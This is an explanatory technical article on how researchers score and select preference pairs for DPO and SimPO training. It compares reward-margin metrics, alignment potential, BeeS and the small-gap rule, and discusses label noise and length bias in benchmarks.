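# Selecting high-quality preference pairs for preference optimisation and checking the selection with a stronger judge model

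## Preference pairs and what makes one good

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example, called a preference pair, has a prompt and two responses, one marked as better (the chosen response) and one as worse (the rejected response). Training makes text like the chosen response more probable and text like the rejected one less probable. Preference optimisation usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and developers use it to make assistants more helpful and less likely to assist with harm.

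Public datasets contain from about ten thousand to a few hundred thousand preference pairs, many of which are poor. Researchers therefore score the pairs and train only on the highest-scoring ones, but it is not obvious what the score should measure.

*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reprints a pair from a widely used dataset in which a user who has been asking about dates calls board games a great idea and asks for others. The chosen response claims expertise in board games and offers to design a custom one. The rejected response suggests dancing, a beach, a hike or cooking together. "Others" might mean other games or other activities, but the chosen response recommends neither, so the preference label is reversed.

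### Where pairs come from

That pair comes from Anthropic-HH, which Anthropic released with the paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). According to a later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), a crowdworker read a prompt with two model-written responses and labelled the more helpful or more harmless one, depending on the task. For the harmlessness data, workers wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. In *Clean First, Align Later*, a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, Yeh and Li (2025) report that the dataset has 169,352 pairs.

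*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how much work more careful human labelling takes. At least three people rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. When the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the response, and the researchers kept the three ratings closest to one another. They discarded about half of all annotations and ended with 10,681 prompts, each with two responses. Agreement on helpfulness (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.465 at the start to 0.791 at the end. Part of that rise is automatic, because the last step removed the samples on which raters still disagreed.

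A language model can replace the annotators as judge. To build *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It scored all four answers together, which keeps the scale more consistent than scoring them separately. Researchers commonly convert the scores to preference pairs for training, and the version that Yeh and Li use has 60,917 pairs.

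The cheapest way to build preference pairs uses a reward model, which is trained to give responses a numerical score for quality, instead of people or a large judge. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, kept the UltraFeedback prompts but replaced the responses. They sampled five answers per prompt from the target model (the model to be trained), scored them with a reward model called PairRM, and took the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest as rejected. They later repeated this with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM. The resulting Llama, Mistral and Gemma variants of UltraFeedback are the standard datasets for testing selection methods. They let the target model learn from text it would itself produce, but their labels are the reward model's own rankings, so the same reward model can't be used to find wrong labels.

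### How labels go wrong

Yeh and colleagues drew 160 pairs at random from Anthropic-HH and had three members of their own lab relabel them. The annotators could prefer one response or mark both as good or both as bad, and the majority decided the label. The majority preferred the originally rejected response in 25 per cent of the pairs and found both responses bad in another 25 per cent. These figures are not precise error rates, because the sampling error is about seven percentage points either way and the annotators agreed only moderately (Fleiss's kappa of 0.46). Still, they make it unlikely that nearly all the original labels are right.

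Carelessness is only one cause. Some questions have no right answer unless the annotator knows the user. When a user asks for more things to do in San Diego, for example, one response suggests Legoland and the zoo, while the other suggests shopping and craft beer. Some annotators reward a clarifying question where others want a direct recommendation, and people who share a criterion can still differ over how bad a flaw must be before it counts. In other pairs, both responses give harmful advice (in one case, how to burgle a neighbour's house), or both are false or irrelevant. The original form had no "both are bad" option, so the crowdworker had to pick one anyway.

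Yeh and colleagues attributed 37 per cent of the disagreements between annotators to differing thresholds, 29 per cent to differing criteria, 28 per cent to subjective questions and 2 per cent to outright mistakes. These shares exclude pairs where the annotators agreed that the rejected response was better, which is where mistakes would be concentrated. Even so, much label noise comes from pairs that never had a clear answer rather than from reversed labels.

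Reward models also make errors. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu et al., 2025) gives an example from the Gemma variant of UltraFeedback. The prompt supplies the plot of the film *Zulu Dawn*, asks what Zulu soldiers are called, and requires "No answer" if the plot does not contain the answer. The plot does not contain it, but ArmoRM gave 11.2 to the response "Impis" and 5.0 to the response that correctly declined, so the wrong answer became the chosen one by a wide margin. Errors are probably more common where the margin is narrow. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong et al., 2025) models the label as the true difference in reward plus a random error, so a small error can flip a close pair.

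Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with those of three human annotators on 400 pairs, only a quarter of them from UltraFeedback itself. With ties allowed and chance agreement at 33 per cent, GPT-4 agreed with an individual annotator 59.7 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 55 to 58 per cent agreement between annotators. Judges also have systematic biases, such as favouring long answers, which a larger sample does not average out.

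### From comparisons to a training loss

To train on comparisons one needs a link between "better" and a number. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Suppose each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

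where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference matters. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, 1 gives 73 per cent and 6 gives 99.8 per cent. Fitting $r$ so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible yields a reward model.

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains such a reward model and then tunes the language model to earn high reward. A penalty, with strength $\beta$, keeps the language model close to its starting point, the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The penalised problem has a known solution, in which the best language model $\pi$ reweights the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by the reward:

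$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs nothing more than that difference. What remains is the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$: how much more probable the model makes a response than the reference model does. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO) on one pair is

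$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

In an invented example with $\beta = 0.1$, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −42 and the rejected response −40. The partly trained model gives them −38 and −45. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × (−38 + 42) = 0.4 and 0.1 × (−45 + 40) = −0.5. Their difference, the implicit reward margin, is 0.9, so the model's Bradley-Terry probability for the recorded choice is 71 per cent and the loss is 0.34.

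Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient for each pair is weighted by $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, here 0.29, so the update is larger when the model scores the rejected response higher relative to the chosen one. The weight exceeds one half when the model's ordering contradicts the label. This helps when the label is right. When the label is wrong and the model had the order right, the pair gets a larger weight than it would if it were labelled correctly.

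### SimPO, and scoring a pair before training

Before training, the implicit reward margin is zero for every pair, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so both models give each response the same probability. Their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so every response has an implicit reward of zero.

SimPO, the method of Meng and colleagues, offers a way out, though they designed it for another purpose. They objected that DPO's reward is not the quantity that governs what a model writes, which is roughly the average log-probability per token. After DPO training, only about half of their training pairs had the higher average on the chosen response. They therefore dropped the reference model and used the average itself, with $|y|$ the number of tokens:

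$$\hat r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x), \qquad L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_w) - \hat r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_l) - \gamma\big).$$

The constant $\gamma$ is a target margin by which the chosen response should win. SimPO divides by length because each extra token lowers the total log-probability, so a raw total penalises long responses. Training on the raw total pushes the model to compensate by inflating the probability of long text. In the invented pair, the totals before training are −42 for the chosen response and −40 for the rejected one, which favours the rejected response. If the chosen response has 30 tokens and the rejected one has 20, the averages are −1.4 and −2.0. With $\beta = 2$, the SimPO rewards are then −2.8 and −4.0, which gives the chosen response a margin of 1.2, whereas DPO's margin was zero.

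Huang and colleagues use this reward for selection for that reason. It is less precise than DPO's reward because there is no reference model to compare against, so a response can score well merely because its wording is predictable. Deng and colleagues instead keep the DPO form, which requires a short preliminary run in which they train a small model on a random sample of pairs and compare its probabilities before and after training.

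### Three meanings of high quality

In the literature, a "high-quality" preference pair can mean one whose label is correct, so the chosen response really is the better one. It can also mean a pair whose responses are good in themselves, or one that improves the target model when used for training. Papers shift between these meanings, even though a pair can easily meet one criterion without meeting the others.

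The Zulu pair contains a good response but has the wrong label. The burglary pair would train a model to help a burglar whichever response was labelled as chosen. A sound pair can also be of no further use because the model already prefers the right response. Huang and colleagues give an example that asks whether Tabasco and hot sauce are the same. ArmoRM preferred the chosen response by 6.9 points, and the target model's own SimPO rewards already favoured it by 6.3 on a comparable scale. Huang and colleagues conclude that further training on this pair is unnecessary, though they infer this from the scores and not from a training run. How useful a pair is for training also depends on the model, so another model might get the sauce question wrong and learn from the same pair.

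Mediocre responses can still make useful training pairs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports training Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, on pairs whose chosen responses came from a model with only 3 billion. The resulting model averaged 0.4 points higher than the official Tülu 3 model, whose preference data was made using much stronger models. In another run, the chosen responses came from a small Llama model that was worse than Tülu at grade-school mathematics, but Tülu's accuracy in that subject still rose by 5.5 points. The proposed explanation is that the model learns from the difference between the two responses, which can be informative even when neither is very good. If so, filtering for excellent responses may discard useful pairs.

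Correcting labels does not guarantee better training. Yeh and Li found that removing suspect pairs generally produced better models than flipping their labels. Many of the 50 suspect pairs they examined from HelpSteer2 had unusable prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Flipping a label doesn't fix a poor prompt, and it introduces an error if the label was already correct. Their formal definition of bad data therefore covers poor prompts and poor responses as well as unreliable labels. This is sensible for cleaning, but it means that an improvement in the model after cleaning doesn't show how many labels were wrong. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they have no ground truth for the labels, so they judge each method by the model it produces.

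### The benchmarks behind "improves the model"

Researchers usually measure training value with one of two benchmarks. The first, AlpacaEval 2, has 805 instructions. The trained model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one, and GPT-4 Turbo also acts as judge. The win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the trained model's answer.

Length distorts this figure badly. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, moved one model's win rate from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent merely by asking it to be concise or detailed. Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's verdict:

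$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(\text{model term} + \text{length term} + \text{instruction term}\big).$$

The model term measures the general gap between the two models, the length term depends on how much longer one answer is, and the instruction term accounts for differences in prompt difficulty. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates the win rate if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the same two prompts moved the score only from 41.9 to 51.6. The correlation with the rankings of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. For scale, Meng and colleagues list Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 26.0 per cent before preference optimisation, 40.3 after DPO and 44.7 after SimPO.

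Arena-Hard has 500 harder, mostly technical prompts. It uses an older GPT-4 as the baseline and GPT-4 Turbo again as the judge. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced it, reports 98.6 per cent agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings at a cost of 20 dollars per evaluation. Selection papers usually report Arena-Hard's win rate without length control, so a method that only lengthens answers can improve its score more there than on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Because the same model judges both benchmarks, a gain on both is weaker confirmation than gains on two independent tests would be.

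## Scoring pairs by reward margins

The simplest selection metrics subtract one response's reward from the other's. The rewards can come from a separate reward model, which gives the explicit reward margin, or from a language model's own probabilities, which gives the implicit reward margin. Huang and colleagues write the two as

$$M_r = |r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)|, \qquad M_\pi = |\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)|,$$

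where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\hat r$ is the implicit reward of DPO or SimPO. The absolute value makes no difference to the explicit margin when the same reward model also labelled the pairs, because the chosen response then has the higher score by construction. It does matter for the implicit margin. A language model can give the rejected response the higher implicit reward, and the absolute value hides this. Write $m$ for the implicit margin with its sign kept, so that $m$ is positive when the model's ordering matches the label and negative when it contradicts the label. Much of the disagreement between selection methods concerns pairs with a negative $m$.

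### The case for large explicit margins

A large explicit margin suggests a reliable label. In the error model of Deng and colleagues, an error can reverse a label only when it is larger than the true difference in reward. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, they reverse the labels of 31 per cent of pairs whose true difference is 0.5, but only about 0.1 per cent of those whose true difference is 3.

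Deng and colleagues argue that errors do damage even when they don't reverse a label, an effect they call parameter shrinkage. In their model, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, and training tries to recover the weights. For example, if a pair has a true reward difference of 2, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the chosen response an 88 per cent chance of winning. If an error of 1 is equally likely to raise or lower that difference, the chance becomes 95 or 73 per cent, which averages 84 per cent. A model that fits these labels learns a difference of 1.67, because $\sigma(1.67) = 0.84$. With errors of 3 in either direction, it learns a difference of only 0.54.

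This happens because $\sigma$ flattens as the difference grows, so an error that reduces the difference lowers the probability by more than an equally large error in the other direction raises it. Over a whole dataset, the fitted weights shrink towards zero, and if the labels were pure noise, the best weights would be zero.

Keeping only pairs with large margins makes the fitted weights larger. A reward model's margins include its errors, so the pairs with the largest margins tend to be those where the error favoured the chosen response. The preferences in this subset therefore look stronger than they are. Deng and colleagues call the effect on the weights parameter inflation and argue that it offsets the shrinkage, though the two effects need not cancel exactly. They also warn that if a model can order every selected pair correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its weights,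 so training needs regularisation or early stopping.

By the same argument, filtering for large explicit margins can select pairs in which the reward model overrates the chosen response. The *Zulu Dawn* pair easily passes such a filter because ArmoRM scored the wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one.

### The case for small implicit margins

The argument for small implicit margins comes from active learning, in which researchers ask annotators to label the examples a model is least certain about. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) applied it to unlabelled response pairs in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*. They sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts from a Llama-3-8B model that had been through one round of DPO. They then computed implicit margins, using only their size because no response had yet been chosen or rejected. They sent only some of the pairs for labelling,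 and used the reward model PairRM in place of human annotators.

Yang and colleagues give two reasons to expect small margins to be useful, which they present as intuitions rather than a theory. The first is uncertainty. A small margin means the model does not clearly favour either response, so it can learn from the label. The second is novelty. The implicit margin compares how strongly the trained model and the reference model separate the two responses. If both separate them equally, the earlier training has taught the model nothing about this kind of pair.

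Their measurements partly support the first reason. The model's ordering matched PairRM's on 54 to 55 per cent of pairs in the small-margin subsets, barely above chance, and on 61 to 63 per cent in the large-margin subsets. Training on small-margin pairs produced better models than training on random pairs, and training on large-margin pairs produced the worst. When Yang and colleagues ranked pairs across all prompts, leaving out the 5,000 with the largest margins gave a better model than using all 20,000, while leaving out the 5,000 with the smallest margins gave a worse one.

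This evidence applies only partly to datasets that already have labels. PairRM supplied the labels and was also the main standard of evaluation, so every label was correct by that standard. A second evaluation by GPT-4 guarded against models that merely exploited PairRM. In an ordinary dataset, a pair that is hard for the model may also be hard for the annotator, and its label may be wrong. Once labels exist, the pairs with small margins also include some where the model slightly prefers the rejected response, which Yang and colleagues did not need to distinguish from pairs where it slightly prefers the chosen one.

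### Two pairs ranked in opposite orders

Huang and colleagues use two pairs from the Gemma variant of UltraFeedback to show the conflict between the metrics. One is the question about Tabasco and hot sauce, with an explicit margin of 6.9 and an implicit margin of 6.3. In the other, a user proposes a game in which the user and the assistant take turns adding a sentence, and asks whether the assistant is ready. Both responses say yes and ask for the first sentence. ArmoRM scored the chosen response 13.7 and the rejected one 13.0, while the target model's SimPO rewards for them were −3.7 and −2.9. The ArmoRM scores differ by 0.7, which is the explicit margin, and the SimPO rewards differ by 0.8, which is the implicit margin.

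Selecting for large explicit margins keeps the Tabasco pair and drops the game pair, while selecting for small implicit margins does the reverse. Huang and colleagues would drop both, because in each case the model's implicit margin is already about as large as the reward model's explicit margin. For the game pair, this is true only in absolute value, since the implicit margin is −0.8 and the model prefers the rejected response. That error matters little here because the two responses are almost interchangeable.

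### Building the alignment potential metric

Huang and colleagues combine the two margins by asking how far the model is from where training should take it. The derivation of DPO supplies the target: in the best possible model, the implicit margin equals the margin in true reward, written $r^*$. The distance between the current model and the ideal one on a given pair is

$$M_1 = \big|\,\big(r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)\big) - \big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\,\big|.$$

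If the true margin is 3 and the model's margin is 1, then $M_1$ is 2. It is also 2 if the model's margin is 5, but in that case the model has overshot and would need a push downwards. DPO and SimPO can't give one, because their losses always reward a larger margin for the chosen response. Huang and colleagues therefore drop the absolute value:

$$M_+ = \big(r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)\big) - \big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

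The model with a margin of 1 still scores 2, while the model with a margin of 5 now scores −2, so its pair falls to the bottom of the ranking.

Nobody knows the true reward, so in practice a reward model has to replace $r^*$, and this brings its errors into the metric. On the Zulu pair, ArmoRM favoured the wrong answer by 6.2 points. The target model gave the wrong answer a SimPO reward of −8.9 and the right one −3.4, so its margin was −5.5. This gives

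$$M_+ = 6.2 - (-5.5) = 11.7,$$

nearly seven times the dataset's average. The more firmly the model resists a wrong label, the higher $M_+$ ranks the pair. Huang and colleagues respond by taking the absolute value of each margin separately:

$$M_{AP} = |r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)| - |\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)|.$$

They call this the alignment potential. For the Zulu pair it is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, which is below the dataset's average of about 1.3. A pair now scores high only if the reward model's margin is large and the language model's margin is very small.

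In a dataset labelled by the reward model, $M_+$ and $M_{AP}$ are identical whenever $m$ is positive. When $m$ is negative, $M_{AP}$ is lower by twice the size of $m$, which is 11 points for the Zulu pair. The penalty is the same when the label is right and the model is badly wrong, even though such a pair could correct the model's mistake. Choosing $M_{AP}$ over $M_+$ therefore assumes that strong contradictions come from bad labels more often than from bad models. Huang and colleagues support this assumption with a check in which GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often on pairs selected by $M_{AP}$.

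The last step also departs from the derivation, because $M_{AP}$ no longer measures the distance between the model's margin and the target. On the Zulu pair, that distance is 11.7 points, from a margin of −5.5 to a target of 6.2, however unreliable the target may be. $M_{AP}$ is better understood as the reward model's margin minus a penalty that grows as the model's own margin moves away from zero in either direction.

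### What beta does to the ranking

The implicit reward contains the factor $\beta$, so changing $\beta$ scales the implicit margin but not the explicit one. The two older metrics are therefore limiting cases of $M_{AP}$. It ranks pairs by largest explicit margin as $\beta$ approaches zero, because the implicit term vanishes, and by smallest implicit margin as $\beta$ grows without limit, because the implicit term dominates.

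Doubling $\beta$ reverses the order of the two example pairs. With the published margins, the Tabasco pair scores 6.9 − 6.3 = 0.6 and the game pair scores 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, so the Tabasco pair ranks higher. With $\beta$ doubled, the scores become 6.9 − 12.6 = −5.7 and 0.7 − 1.6 = −0.9, so the game pair ranks higher. The theory does not fix the relative scale of the two margins, because there is no natural way to convert a reward model's points into log-probabilities.

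For the actual selection, Huang and colleagues divide each margin by its standard deviation across the dataset ($\sigma_r$ or $\sigma_\pi$) and multiply the implicit part by a weight $\alpha$, chosen from 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2.5 and 5:

$$M_{AP} = \frac{M_r}{\sigma_r} - \alpha\,\frac{M_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}.$$

Huang and colleagues weighted the implicit margin by 2.5 for the two datasets with ArmoRM labels and by 1 for the dataset with PairRM labels. At 2.5, an implicit margin one standard deviation larger lowers a pair's score as much as an explicit margin 2.5 standard deviations larger raises it. The selected subset should therefore resemble one chosen for small implicit margins more than one chosen for large explicit margins. Huang and colleagues list the need to tune this weight as a limitation. Tuning also makes comparisons with the two simple margins slightly uneven, since neither has a setting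 to tune.

### Training on the top 40 per cent

To test the metric, Huang and colleagues kept the top 40 per cent of each dataset, about 24,000 pairs, and trained on them with SimPO. Compared with a random 40 per cent, selection by $M_{AP}$ raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 6.2 points for Gemma-2-9B-it. On Arena-Hard the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selection by $M_{AP}$ also outperformed selection by either margin alone, including when PairRM supplied the labels for Llama and when DPO replaced SimPO for Gemma.

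A raw win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts can have a sampling error of up to 1.8 points, so Llama's 2.5-point gain there is weak evidence on its own. Gemma's gains are harder to attribute to chance.

A second experiment compares $M_{AP}$ with the explicit margin on newly generated data. Huang and colleagues had the target model rewrite 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts into new ones. The model answered each new prompt five times, and ArmoRM picked the best and worst answers. They then selected 10,000 of the new pairs by explicit margin or by $M_{AP}$ and trained on these together with the original 10,000. In a further comparison, they added 10,000 unselected pairs from other UltraFeedback prompts. Each cell below gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the win rate on Arena-Hard.

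| Model and loss | Unselected UltraFeedback pairs | New pairs with largest $M_r$ | New pairs with largest $M_{AP}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 42.7 / 35.0 | 40.0 / 31.4 | 42.8 / 35.4 |
| Llama, SimPO | 35.8 / 28.5 | 41.1 / 32.6 | 43.8 / 34.6 |
| Gemma, DPO | 62.6 / 56.4 | 63.3 / 56.0 | 63.9 / 56.6 |
| Gemma, SimPO | 66.4 / 53.5 | 66.8 / 61.0 | 66.9 / 60.9 |

On Llama, $M_{AP}$ beats the explicit margin by 2 to 4 points. On Gemma, the two perform about the same, although Gemma gained the most from $M_{AP}$ over random selection. With Llama and DPO, the unselected pairs do about as well as those chosen by $M_{AP}$. The benefit of combining the margins therefore varies considerably with the model and the loss, and in some settings the explicit margin alone works nearly as well.

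### The convergence theorem

Huang and colleagues also prove that training on the pairs with the largest gap reaches the ideal model in fewer than half as many steps as training on random pairs.

Suppose a prompt has $n$ possible responses and training can adjust the implicit reward of each response separately. A response's error is its implicit reward minus its true reward. Only differences between rewards matter, so the model is perfect when all the errors are equal, and the variance $V$ of the errors measures how far it is from perfect. For any two responses, $M_1$ is the absolute difference between their errors. A DPO update on the pair with the ideal step size moves both errors to their average, which lowers $V$ by $M_1^2/(2n)$.

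Two responses drawn at random have an average squared distance of $2V$, so a random update removes $1/n$ of the variance on average. The pair with the largest $M_1$ consists of the responses with the highest and lowest errors. The squared distance between them is at least $4V$, because the variance of a set of numbers is at most a quarter of their squared range. Updating on that pair therefore removes at least $2/n$ of the variance.

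With ten responses, each random update leaves 90 per cent of the variance on average, while each update on the largest gap leaves at most 80 per cent. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of its starting size means reducing the variance to a hundredth. This takes $\ln 0.01/\ln 0.9 \approx 44$ steps with random selection and at most $\ln 0.01/\ln 0.8 \approx 21$ with selection by $M_1$. Huang and colleagues found a larger difference in a simulation with ten responses and random rewards, where random selection took about six times as many steps.

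The theorem concerns $M_1$ computed from true rewards, not $M_{AP}$ computed from a noisy reward model. With ArmoRM's scores, $M_1$ gives the Zulu pair 11.7 and selects it first, which $M_{AP}$ is meant to prevent. The theorem therefore supports training on the pairs with the largest gap, but not the correction that makes this usable with imperfect labels.

The theorem's other assumptions are also far from practice. It assumes the trainer can choose a new pair after every update, whereas a dataset filter scores all pairs once before training starts. It also assumes each response has its own parameter, so training on one pair doesn't affect other prompts, whereas a real language model generalises across prompts. Both methods end at the same ideal model under the theorem, so it predicts faster training but not the better final model that the benchmark results suggest.

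### BeeS: using the implicit margin as a second opinion

Deng and colleagues combine the same two kinds of margin in a rule called BeeS, but they treat a large positive implicit margin as a reason to select a pair. The explicit margin comes from a reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The implicit margin comes from the short preliminary run, for which they used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 2,000 pairs. This small model is separate from the target model and provides a second check on the label, so a large positive margin counts as evidence that the label is right. In $M_{AP}$ the implicit margin describes what the target model has already learned, so a large positive margin means that the model has less left to learn from the pair.

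BeeS first converts each margin into a number between 0 and 1. With a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$,

$$p(m) = \frac{\min(\max(m, L),\, U) - L}{U - L}.$$

Margins at or below $L$ become 0, margins at or above $U$ become 1, and those in between rise in a straight line. Deng and colleagues set $L = -2$ and place $U$ where the data thin out, for instance where fewer than 30 pairs have a larger margin. The cap stops a few extreme margins from dominating the ranking. The rule then multiplies the two numbers and normalises the result:

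$$P = \frac{p_{\text{ex}}\, p_{\text{im}}}{p_{\text{ex}}\, p_{\text{im}} + (1 - p_{\text{ex}})(1 - p_{\text{im}})}.$$

Suppose that $U$ is 8, so that $p(m) = (m+2)/10$. A pair with two margins of 4 gets 0.6 from each source, and its combined score is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69, which is higher than 0.6 because the sources agree. A second pair, on which the sources conflict, has an explicit margin of 6 and an implicit margin of −1. These give 0.8 and 0.1, and the combined score is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18) = 0.31. Selection by explicit margin alone would have ranked the second pair above the first.

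Deng and colleagues describe the rule as strict, meaning that a low margin from either source should give a pair low priority. The formula only partly does this. A pair with margins of 7.5 and 0.5 has the same total as the pair with two 4s, but its numbers are 0.95 and 0.25 and its score is 0.86, which is higher than 0.69. Close to 1, a small increase in one number outweighs a large decrease in the other. A margin at or below −2 from either source gives a score of 0, because it makes the product zero, and a margin at the upper bound gives a score of 1. If a pair has one of each, the formula is 0/0. Few pairs reach the upper bound, given how Deng and colleagues set it.

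The formula combines the two scores using Bayes' rule, assuming beforehand that each response is equally likely to be the better one. It is correct only if the two sources err independently, given which response is better. If the second source copied the first, two scores of 0.6 should combine to 0.6, but the formula would return 0.69.

On four datasets, Deng and colleagues found almost no correlation between explicit and implicit margins, but a strong correlation between implicit margins from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They take this as support for combining an explicit margin with an implicit one and for using a small model in place of the target. The results show that neither kind of margin duplicates the other, and that a second implicit margin would add little to the first.

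A near-zero correlation between the two margins doesn't establish that their errors are independent, as the formula requires. Both margins are supposed to rise with the true difference in quality, so they should correlate even if their errors are unrelated. A correlation near zero suggests that at least one margin carries little information about quality, or that the two measure different things. A direct test would use pairs with trusted labels to check whether both sources make mistakes on the same pairs. Shared mistakes are plausible because both models descend from Llama and could have learned the same preference for long answers.

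The formula's inputs aren't true probabilities either. With $L = -2$ and $U = 8$, a margin of zero becomes 0.2, whereas the Bradley-Terry model gives it a probability of 0.5. Deng and colleagues use the results only to rank pairs, so their order matters more than their exact values. But the choice of bounds also changes the order, so $L$ and $U$ are working settings, like $\alpha$ in $M_{AP}$.

### The small-gap rule and its gradient argument

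Qi, Xu and Jin (2025, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*) score pairs only by the implicit margin, which they call the reward gap, and use the 10 per cent with the smallest gaps to train other models. They compute the gap with a preference-trained Llama-3-8B model, using the same model before that training as the reference. Scoring takes four passes per pair, because both models have to process both responses. On one dataset of 77,000 pairs, scoring, selecting and training on the subset took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on all the pairs.

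The main argument for the rule rests on the weight that each pair carries in DPO's gradient, which is $\sigma(-m)$ in the notation used here. The weight rises from almost zero for a large positive $m$ to one half at $m = 0$, and Qi and colleagues conclude that pairs with small gaps give the strongest training signal. They add an argument from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the model gives the chosen response a probability $p = \sigma(m)$ of being better, its uncertainty is

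$$H(p) = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is greatest at $p = 0.5$, where the gap is zero.

Both arguments favour a gap of zero over a large positive gap. They part ways below zero.

| Implicit margin $m$ | Gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

The gradient weight keeps rising as the gap falls below zero, and approaches 1 for pairs that the scoring model would confidently reverse. Qi and colleagues state this limit but exclude negative gaps, which they consider undesirable, and argue that well-aligned preference data has gaps of zero or more. Their claim that the weight is greatest at zero holds only under that restriction.

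The selection procedure does not impose the restriction. Qi and colleagues specify that they rank pairs by the signed value of the gap, not its absolute value, and keep every pair below a threshold. A pair with a gap of −4 therefore comes before one with a gap of −1, and both come before one with a gap of 0. This puts the pairs whose scores most strongly contradict the label first. If the scores contradict more than a tenth of the labels, a budget of 10 per cent contains only such pairs. This could realistically happen, since the annotators of Yeh and colleagues preferred the rejected response in a quarter of their sample from Anthropic-HH.

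Ranking pairs by the absolute value of the gap, or removing negative gaps first, would match the stated reasoning better. The current rule is closer to $M_+$ than to the approach of Yang and colleagues, who looked for pairs on which the model had no clear preference.

The lengths of the selected responses are consistent with the rule taking pairs from the negative end of the scale, though this is only indirect evidence. The gap is a sum over tokens, so longer responses tend to produce larger gaps, whether positive or negative, and selecting gaps near zero should favour short responses. In Qi and colleagues' subset of the Skywork dataset, chosen responses average 2,198 tokens, against 2,057 in the full dataset, and rejected responses average 2,506, against 2,337.

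The model that computes the gap also differs from the model that learns from the pair. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ applies in training only when $m$ is the margin of the model being trained. At the start of DPO, the target model's implicit margin is zero on every pair, so every pair has a weight of one half, whatever gap the scoring model found. The argument therefore holds only if pairs that are difficult for one model are also difficult for another. Qi and colleagues infer that they are, because three different scoring models led to similar results after training. Deng and colleagues found a strong correlation between two small Llama models, which also suggests that difficulty carries over.

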